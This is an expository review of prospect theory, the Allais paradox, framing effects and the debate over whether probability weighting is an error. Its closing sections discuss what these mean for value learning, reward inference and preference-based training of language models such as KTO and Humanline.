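Suppose that r(p) = p² and that $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million. The certain million is then worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10², or about 0.990, so she takes the million. In the second problem, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.012 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020, so she takes the gamble. She makes both Allais choices without misjudging any probability. The same r does not produce the common-ratio choices, because reducing both winning chances by the same factor also reduces the values of both options by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Other functions that Buchak allows do produce those choices.

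For gains, her rule has the same form as cumulative prospect theory, with r in place of w. But r represents a considered view of how much the worst cases should matter, while w may simply reflect how people perceive probabilities. Her defence does not extend to framing effects. The rule depends only on final outcomes and their probabilities, so it gives the same value to "200 saved" and "400 die", and to the matching options in Problems 11 and 12.

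Abandoning step 4 has drawbacks. A person who accepts independence can ignore everything that two options have in common, while one who follows Buchak's rule may have to consider all of it, including, in principle, the rest of her life. Someone who takes the million still doesn't know how her health or career will go, so even the "certain" option is a gamble once those outcomes are included. Critics have shown that on one natural way of including such background risks, Buchak's model implies risk-seeking preferences about Allais's gambles.

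The philosopher John Broome defends independence differently, by describing the outcomes more fully. If disappointment makes winning nothing after turning down a certain million worse than ordinary nothing, then the two problems contain different outcomes and the Allais choices violate no axiom. The disappointment may have to be severe. With the utilities used above, expected utility theory recommends the certain million only if the disappointing nothing has a utility below −9, making it more than nine times as bad as the million is good. If $5 million has only 1.2 times the utility of $1 million, a utility below −1 is enough.

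Broome's approach could make the theory empty, since anyone can make any pair of choices consistent with it by finding some difference between the outcomes. He therefore distinguishes outcomes only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, "saved" and "not dead" count as the same outcome, but the axioms can't determine whether the Allais choices are rational until someone has decided which feelings and features are worth caring about. The approach also doesn't justify the choices of a person who would feel no disappointment and simply wants to avoid the risk.

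### A money pump

The Allais choices may also cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman mention the money pump, a common argument for transitivity in which someone with cyclic preferences pays for a series of exchanges that returns her to where she began. The Allais choices are not cyclic, but someone who makes them can lose money in a similar way if she learns something between the exchanges.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described an example in a 2008 blog post. Suppose a woman prefers $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. The 1992 estimates of prospect theory imply both preferences. At noon someone will roll a hundred-sided die, and if it shows more than 34, she gets nothing. Otherwise, at 12:05 she gets $24,000 if a switch is set to A, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if it is set to B.

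The switch starts at A. Before noon, A gives a 34% chance of $24,000 and B a 33% chance of $27,000, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die shows 34 or less, A now gives $24,000 for certain, so she pays another penny to move it back. If she had left the switch alone, she would have faced the same prizes and kept the one or two pennies.

She can avoid this loss in two ways. She can plan to pay the first penny and then leave the switch at B, and keep to that plan. At 12:05 she would have to pass up a certain $24,000 that she would now prefer, but the economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that someone who cares about a gamble as a whole has no reason to ignore the risks she has already run. Or she can foresee that she will switch back, and so never pay the first penny. She then loses no money but ends up with A, although before noon she preferred B. She would even pay someone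 not to tell her how the die landed, since without that news she would leave the switch at B. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether her goals include facing the gambles she prefers, or only the prizes she might receive.

Many real people would probably escape this trap for a less respectable reason. In Problem 10, most people ignored the shared first stage. Anyone who treats the noon roll this way prefers A from the start and never pays the first penny. To collect that penny, Yudkowsky's bookmaker would have to quote the overall chances before noon and describe only the remaining stage afterwards. So violating invariance would protect these people from a trap that exploits violations of independence.

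### Wording and information

The best defence of framing effects is that different wordings can convey different information. In the disease problem, for example, Mandel reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The certain programme might then save more than 200 people, while "at least 400 will die" leaves room for more deaths, so it would be sensible to choose the programme under the first wording and reject it under the second, as most people do. In one of Mandel's experiments, most people reported reading the number as a minimum, and only they showed a framing effect.

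Experiments that change the wording give this explanation less support. When Mandel added "exactly", the difference between the two groups fell from 32 percentage points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and the framing effect survived the same change in the larger rerun by Simmons and Nelson. Another approach is to state both halves of the certain option: "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Anton Kühberger found in 1995 that this eliminated the effect. But DeKay reports in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026) that, in an experiment with 1,697 participants, an effect remained among 477 people who chose between fully described options. Incomplete descriptions explain part of the usual result but evidently not all of it.

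McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, extend the argument about information. People tend to call a cup "half empty" if it was previously full, and to describe a strong research team by its successes rather than its failures. A patient who hears that 85% of people survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, can therefore reasonably infer that it compares well with the alternatives. This reasoning works for descriptions of a single thing. In the disease problem, both programmes are described in the same wording, so the wording would have to hint that one is better than the other, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that it does. They also doubt that people read sums of money as minimums, and if people don't, the bonus problems remain unexplained.

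Their second defence is that a rational person need not have a preference between every two options. Someone who considers the first of two attributes two to three times as important as the second has no settled ranking between an option that scores 5 on both and one that scores 4 on the first and 7.5 on the second. If the wording determines which she picks, neither choice is worse by her own standards. This could excuse a switch in the disease problem, where it is hard to weigh saving some people for certain against a chance of saving everyone. It cannot excuse the paired money decisions in which most respondents chose the worse combination, because everyone has a preference between more money and less.

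### What people endorse on reflection

If the choices are mistakes, one might expect people to correct them once someone explains the principle. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory includes a version of independence, corrected his. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, he violated his own theory when he first saw the paradox, then convinced himself that he had made an error. He rewrote the gambles as lotteries with numbered tickets, found that he still preferred the safer option on the tickets whose prizes differed, and changed his second choice to match.

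Other people have been harder to persuade. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people an argument against the choice they had made. Those who had violated independence received Savage's argument, and those who had obeyed it received Allais's. When they chose again, violating independence was still the most common pattern. But the sample was small and the money was hypothetical, so researchers at the University of Osnabrück reran the test with 147 paid subjects and published the results in 2023.

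Before reading the arguments, 41% of people violated independence, about as many in the reverse direction as in Allais's. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, and Allais's persuaded 31 of 87. Afterwards, the overall rate of violation had hardly changed, but 50 people showed the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse. The experiment favoured that result to some extent, since nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern. Still, people did not simply agree with whatever they read, and a fair number who had obeyed independence violated it in choices for money after reading an argument against it.

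In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck obtained a result more favourable to Savage by asking subjects about the independence rule before giving them the choices. 83% of subjects wanted their decisions to follow the rule, and three quarters of those then violated it. When the inconsistent subjects were shown the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% decided not to follow the rule. Independence seems to appeal to people more as a general rule than in cases where following it means giving up a sure gain.

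For framing, Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people were puzzled by their conflicting answers and wished to be consistent, but they gave no figures. In 1993, Deborah Frisch reported that among people who had switched between the two versions of the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said afterwards that the versions should be treated alike. McKenzie and colleagues also presented arguments on both sides. In their version of the disease problem, about a fifth of participants switched, and these people rated responding differently as fairly reasonable, at an average of 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3. The arguments barely changed anyone's rating. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments.

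So people accept invariance less readily than Tversky and Kahneman supposed, but that may not count against invariance. The psychologist Jonathan Baron argues that philosophical debate alone should determine the standards for judging choices, because a standard drawn from people's responses is a poor benchmark for finding their biases. People do endorse dominance when they can see it, as they did once Tversky and Kahneman had combined the money gambles for them.

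### Taste or difficulty

Buchak's defence covers a person who weights probabilities because of her attitude to risk, but not someone who merely finds gambles hard to value. The economist Ryan Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to tell the two apart by removing the risk. He showed participants sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing, and asked what each set was worth to them. Under one rule, the participant received the contents of a random box, which makes the set a lottery. Under the other, she received the average of all the boxes, here $22.50 for certain. Oprea calls this second version a "mirror" of the lottery, and valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

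Participants made this mistake in the pattern that prospect theory predicts for risk. They overvalued mirrors in which few boxes held a prize and undervalued those in which most did, and they did the reverse for losses. These distortions were about as large as those for lotteries, and people with larger distortions for mirrors also had larger ones for lotteries. Participants also appeared loss averse when mirrors mixed positive and negative amounts. Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of adding up complicated objects, so it reveals little about people's tastes and should not guide policy.

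Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied that the participants were confused. Simonsohn reports on Data Colada that 75% made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of mirrors was their exact value, but valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. In the whole sample, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. About 3% did so in earlier experiments. Careless answers can also produce the pattern prospect theory predicts, because someone who picks at random from a scale up to $25 will, on average, overvalue a set worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

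In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to train participants and that errors fell sharply as participants received corrections. He also shows that the result depends on using medians. Even among participants who made no errors, average valuations of mirrors deviated from the true value in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations remained. In *“Complexity” 2*, Simonsohn (2025) responds that averages describe almost nobody in these data. For the mirror worth $2.50, only about 3% of the participants who made no errors gave a valuation near the average.

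Both points can be true. Most people who understood the task valued mirrors correctly, and those who misvalued them tended to err in the familiar direction. It is hard to attribute the whole pattern for lotteries to difficulty, since the typical careful participant showed it only for lotteries, but the errors on mirrors give a reason to suspect that difficulty adds to it. Random answering is not a good defence of the tastes interpretation because, as Oprea notes in *Reply to Data Colada*, answers that drift towards the middle of the scale are among the shortcuts he designed mirrors to detect.

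Wakker accepts that riskless choices can show the same distortions but rejects what Oprea infers from them. Kahneman and Tversky derived their curves from general features of perception, such as how people respond to changes in brightness or temperature, so finding similar curves without risk supports the theory. In a footnote, Oprea defines "preference" as a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, whereas economists ordinarily use the word for whatever people choose. This difference in terms obscures some agreement. Both regard probability weighting as largely irrational, and Oprea says that he is supporting one long-standing interpretation of prospect theory over another. They still disagree about how much an individual's choice would change if the gamble were easy to value.

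### Three tests for error

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways of judging whether choices are mistakes. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the chooser's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. The term is deliberately broader than "mistake", because a shortcut that sometimes leads to a worse option may still be worth taking if it saves enough effort.

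In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30, or between versions of these options with the winning probabilities divided by five. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's average payout in about half of the choices and $1 below it in the rest. People took the sure sum 74% of the time. When the probabilities were divided by five, they chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often, which is the common-ratio effect.

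The first method tests understanding. Participants filled in a table of the chances and payments for each option, and got 11% of the tables wrong. Those who filled them in correctly were more cautious than those who did not and showed a larger common-ratio effect, 15 points compared with 8. By this test, neither pattern comes from misunderstanding. In the second method, people rate their confidence in each choice, and low confidence is treated as a sign of error. By this measure, the people who lacked the two patterns were the ones in error. The third method, Oprea's, is to look for the same pattern in riskless tasks, and by this test both patterns were errors.

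Bernheim and colleagues find faults with all three. The first missed a substantial share of the plainly wrong answers in the riskless tasks, so it may also miss errors about risk. Low confidence often meant only that a person was unsure of winning or found the options about equally good. Many participants mistook the riskless tasks for gambles, and the matching patterns shrank sharply among those who did not. Further analysis traced the remaining patterns to causes that do not imply any error in the risky choices. These findings largely remove the researchers' grounds for treating caution and the common-ratio effect as errors. However, the test of understanding is so narrow that passing it does not establish that a choice reflects what the person wants.

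## Prospect theory as a model of people in value learning

Whether probability weighting is a mistake matters to anyone building an AI system that infers people's values from their choices, a task called value learning. The system usually infers a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. The system cannot observe these numbers, so it needs a theory of how they lead to choices. If the theory is wrong, the system will probably infer the wrong numbers.

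### From choices to rewards

Most learners link value to choice with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

V(A) is the value of option A to the person, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If the two options have the same value, she picks each half the time. The learner searches for the rewards that make the choices it has seen most likely. Economists call this model of choice a binary logit model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns from their comparisons to score responses.

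The formula allows only for random mistakes. Getting β wrong does fairly little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this error amounts to multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Systematic departures from the assumed theory do more harm.

When outcomes are uncertain, the learner also needs a rule for calculating V, and the usual rule is expected utility. Suppose it observes a woman who chooses as prospect theory predicts with the 1992 estimates. For her, 3,000 is worth 0.776 times as much as 4,000. Her decision weight for an 80% chance is 0.607, so she takes 3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of 4,000. The learner can explain this choice only by inferring that 3,000 is worth more than 0.8 times as much to her as 4,000.

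Asking her more questions doesn't solve the problem. If the learner raises the chance of 4,000 until she finds it as good as 3,000 for sure, it will reach about 94% and infer that the ratio of the utility of 3,000 to that of 4,000 is 0.94. If it asks what chance of 4,000 is as good as a 25% chance of 3,000, she will answer about 14.8%, which implies a ratio of 0.59. A learner that combines the two kinds of question will infer a ratio between these, depending on how many of each it asks.

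The error can lead to choices that are hard to defend. With a ratio of 0.94, the learner would choose a 25% chance of 3,000 for her over a 20% chance of 4,000, by 0.235 to 0.200. She would have chosen the 20% chance herself, and so would an adviser who combined her actual values with the true probabilities, by 0.200 to 0.194.

### Learners that assume prospect theory

The obvious remedy is to build prospect theory into the learner. Tung, Wu and colleagues tried this in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), using a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could go forward, slow down, stop or turn. Its reward depended on five features, including progress, distance from people and the number of collisions. Pedestrians moved unpredictably, so the researchers simulated each action 50 times to get a range of outcomes.

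Simulated users, rather than human subjects, then compared pairs of actions. Some followed expected utility theory, some followed prospect theory with the 1992 estimates, and others had stronger distortions. One learner assumed expected utility, while another assumed cumulative prospect theory and estimated its parameters along with the rewards. Each learner did better with users who matched its assumption. When the users followed prospect theory, the expected utility learner stayed well behind even as it received more comparisons.

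Tung and colleagues measured regret, which they define as the value of the action the simulated user would choose minus the value of the action the learner selects. This makes the user's own choice the benchmark, including any distortion in how she weighs probabilities. With the 1992 estimates, she gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 0.04, so she may want the robot to take a long detour around a small risk of collision. A robot that used her exact rewards but the true probabilities might go straight ahead. The definition does not specify whether "value" includes her distortions. If it does, that robot would have positive regret. If it doesn't, the robot could outperform the user and have negative regret.

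Low regret could therefore come from either copying the user's attitude to risk or serving her values. Tung and colleagues suggest that the prospect theory learner separates the two, which is plausible, but comparing the inferred rewards with the true ones would test this more directly. The robot should probably take the detour if the user would stand by her caution on reflection. If she is just bad at judging small risks, the robot could serve her better by calculating them for her.

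Earlier work showed that the learner's model of the person matters a great deal. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) found in user studies that cumulative prospect theory predicted people's risky choices better than a model of people as rational apart from noise. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight departures from perfect rationality and found that a learner with the wrong model could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess.

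An irrational person could reveal more about her values than a rational one if the learner modelled her correctly. In one driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares about speed, so her driving doesn't show which is true. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed reveals this by starting to overtake on the wrong side. In the first set of simulations, the bias modelled on prospect theory was the only one of the eight that never helped the learner. That version compressed gains and losses and gave losses more weight, but it did not distort probabilities, so the result does not cover probability weighting.

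No model of people will be perfect, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much small errors in the model affect the inferred rewards. They proved that in the worst case, even a tiny error in the model can lead to a large error in the rewards. Their proof relies on a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happens to observe. But they also proved that the expected squared error in the rewards is at most proportional to the average error in the model when behaviour responds to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla.

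In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid choosing a theory by training a neural network to learn how people turn rewards into actions. The network could do better than a wrong assumption, but its inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of its flexibility.

Most of these tests use simulated people so that the researchers know the true rewards. Chan and colleagues note that to check the inferences against real people's values, an experimenter would first have to infer those values, and could make the same mistakes as the learner.

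### What choices cannot reveal

This difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is whatever turns her rewards into behaviour, biases included. The learner sees only the behaviour. They prove that any reward function at all fits any behaviour if one chooses a suitable planner. Three absurd accounts, for instance, fit everything a person does:

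- she wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless;
- she wants to do exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational;
- she wants the opposite, and always does the worst thing possible.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule these out, because a short program can construct each of them from a description of the behaviour, which makes them among the simplest accounts available. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with both the rewards and the planner reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from behaviour alone.

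The absurd accounts are little worry in practice, since few people would object to assuming that others usually act in their own interests. Probability weighting is harder because both main interpretations are sensible. Suppose the woman from the earlier example can have 3,000 for sure or a 90% chance of 4,000. If her weighting is an error, the gamble is better for her, with a value of 0.900 against 0.776 for the sure 3,000. If it reflects a considered attitude to risk, as Buchak's theory would allow, the sure 3,000 is better, because the gamble's value falls to 0.712. Both interpretations imply that she will take the 3,000, so the learner cannot tell which is right by watching her choose.

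Other evidence may help, such as whether she changes her mind when someone explains the probabilities. But the learner must then assume something about when her second thoughts are more reliable than her first. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment to warn that such judgements vary between people and can shift after a single argument.

### Correcting the utilities

Decision analysts, who advise people on choices such as medical treatments, faced a similar problem before AI researchers did. They traditionally used expected utility twice, first to infer a client's utilities from her answers about gambles and then to calculate the best decision. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed using prospect theory for the first step and keeping expected utility for the second.

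In the earlier example, the woman finds a 94% chance of 4,000 as good as 3,000 for sure. A traditional analyst would set the utility of 3,000 at 0.94 times the utility of 4,000. The correction replaces 0.94 with the decision weight of a 94% chance, which is 0.776. The analyst then uses this utility ratio with the true probabilities and recommends an 80% chance of 4,000 over 3,000 for sure, although the woman herself would choose the 3,000.

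Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed the correction because two ways of measuring utility gave systematically different results. Analysts can ask for the sure amount that is as good as a gamble, or for the probability that makes a gamble as good as a sure amount. Expected utility theory implies that both methods should give the same utilities. In an experiment, the correction removed the difference. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend it when the analyst cannot work through the biases with the client in person. Agreement between the methods is a good sign that the correction captures how people answer, but it doesn't show that the client would want the analyst to override her attitude to risk.

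In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the wider practice of reconstructing what people would have chosen without their biases. They argue that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, with no evidence that such an agent exists. Expected utility theory rules out the Allais choices but gives no reason to prefer either of the two consistent patterns. They also cite an experiment in which students who already had a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but neither price is obviously the mistake.

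Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are clear, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Defenders of the practice reply that it need not assume an agent inside anyone's head. *The econ within or the econ above*, for instance, bases it on whether a person's preferences are consistent rather than on how she reasons. This answers the psychological objection, but the same preferences can still be made consistent in several ways.

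*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) has a similar problem. It proposes adjusting β for each response to reduce the influence of biased answers on a reward model. That makes sense when one answer is clearly biased, for example when a rater prefers a false statement because it sounds confident. But with a pair of Allais choices, someone has to decide which of the two to discount.

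The correction picks out one pattern, but which one depends on the parameters. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. Its average for gains corresponds to an exponent of about 0.67 in the value function, compared with the 1992 estimate of 0.88. With the lower exponent, 3,000 is worth 0.825 times as much as 4,000, so the analyst would recommend the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000.

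Nearly all the evidence shows that people respond too little to changes in probability across the middle of the range, but the size of the effect varies widely between studies. Using many features of the studies, Imai and colleagues could explain only about half of the variation in the curvature of the value function and a fifth of the variation in sensitivity to probability. The best single predictor was the method used to measure people's attitudes to risk. This may not be a causal effect, because different kinds of study may have used different methods. Still, a learner should not assume the 1992 parameter estimates are right, and if it fits new ones to each user, they may partly reflect how it asked the questions.

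### Choosing a reference point

Correcting for probability weighting does not solve the problem of framing effects. Diminishing sensitivity alone produces the reversal in the disease problem, so an analyst who removed the weights but kept the value function would still recommend the certain programme when outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

If a learner records only final outcomes, people's answers to the two wordings contradict each other in its model, and it will probably treat the difference as noise. A learner that uses prospect theory can explain both answers if it has the reference point for each. In the model that Tung and colleagues use, the reference point is a number, r, subtracted from the reward of each outcome. Prospect theory does not specify r, so the designer has to set it or estimate it from the same choices that the model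 is supposed to explain.

Even a learner that predicted both answers perfectly would have to decide what to do when it acted for the person. It might look for a neutral wording, but that is hard to define. Stating both the lives saved and the deaths may not be neutral, since DeKay found that a framing effect remained with fully described options. The designer could instead ask each question in several wordings and rely only on the answers that stay the same. This would keep preferences such as wanting more money, but would leave the system without guidance where wording matters most.

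In an assistance game, the AI system does not know the person's utility function and tries to learn it by interacting with her. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that such a system still assumes she has one. Framing effects make this objection more concrete. If a person has no settled preference between two programmes until she reads a description of them, the system may create the preference it is trying to discover.

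*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) includes framing among the biases that can affect the preferences developers collect from people who rate language models' responses.

### Prospect theory in language-model training

Some researchers have built prospect theory's functions into the training of language models. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from labels marking single responses as desirable or undesirable, rather than from comparisons between two responses. The method calculates how much more likely the model has become to produce each response since this stage of training began. It then subtracts a reference point, which reflects how far the model has drifted overall, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. As in prospect theory, the curve flattens as gains and losses grow.

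The method only partly follows the 1992 theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the value function with a logistic curve because it made training more stable. They assumed that people judge a response against everything else the model might produce, and set the reference point accordingly. They left out probability weighting because people never see the full range of responses and their probabilities. The method also has no loss aversion by default. Giving somewhat more weight to desirable responses usually worked better than giving more weight to undesirable ones, although they expect the opposite where avoiding harm matters most, such as in preventing toxic responses.

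KTO matched or outperformed DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% after training with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Removing the reference point lowered the KTO score by 4 points, and replacing the S-shape with a curve that bends only one way lowered it by 11.

These results show that the shape of the curve is useful, but its usefulness can be explained without human psychology. Because the curve is flat at both ends, responses far from the reference point have little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that some of these responses may be mislabeled, so ignoring them can help.

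In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restored probability weighting. They started from the observation that training on a model's own fresh responses ("online" training) usually works better than training on a fixed collection ("offline"), but takes longer. They argue that people perceive a model's possible responses with distorted probabilities, and that training should imitate this perception. To do this, every few steps they update the older copy of the model used for comparison. They also limit how far the probability of each word or word fragment can differ between the two copies before that difference is used in training.

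With these changes, models trained offline followed instructions as well as models trained online, and one version of the training ran more than six times faster. Most of the improvement came from updating the older copy, but matching online training also required limiting the probabilities. The method also worked for mathematics, where a program checks the answers. Models given fresh responses 64 times less often reached the same accuracy, about 59%. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception could still matter because mathematical reasoning uses language. A simpler explanation is that the changes make training on old data work better, whether a person or a program judges the answers.

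Neither study measured how raters perceive probabilities. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of responses in the same way as those of monetary gambles, but acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. Testing the assumption would require asking people how likely they think a model is to produce good and bad responses, then comparing their answers with the true frequencies. Better scores after training are weak evidence for the assumption, because a method can work well for reasons unrelated to the theory that inspired it.

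Developers who replace human raters with language models may get ratings that reflect different attitudes to risk. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found loss aversion of 0.88 to 1.59 in the models' choices, compared with about 2 in people.
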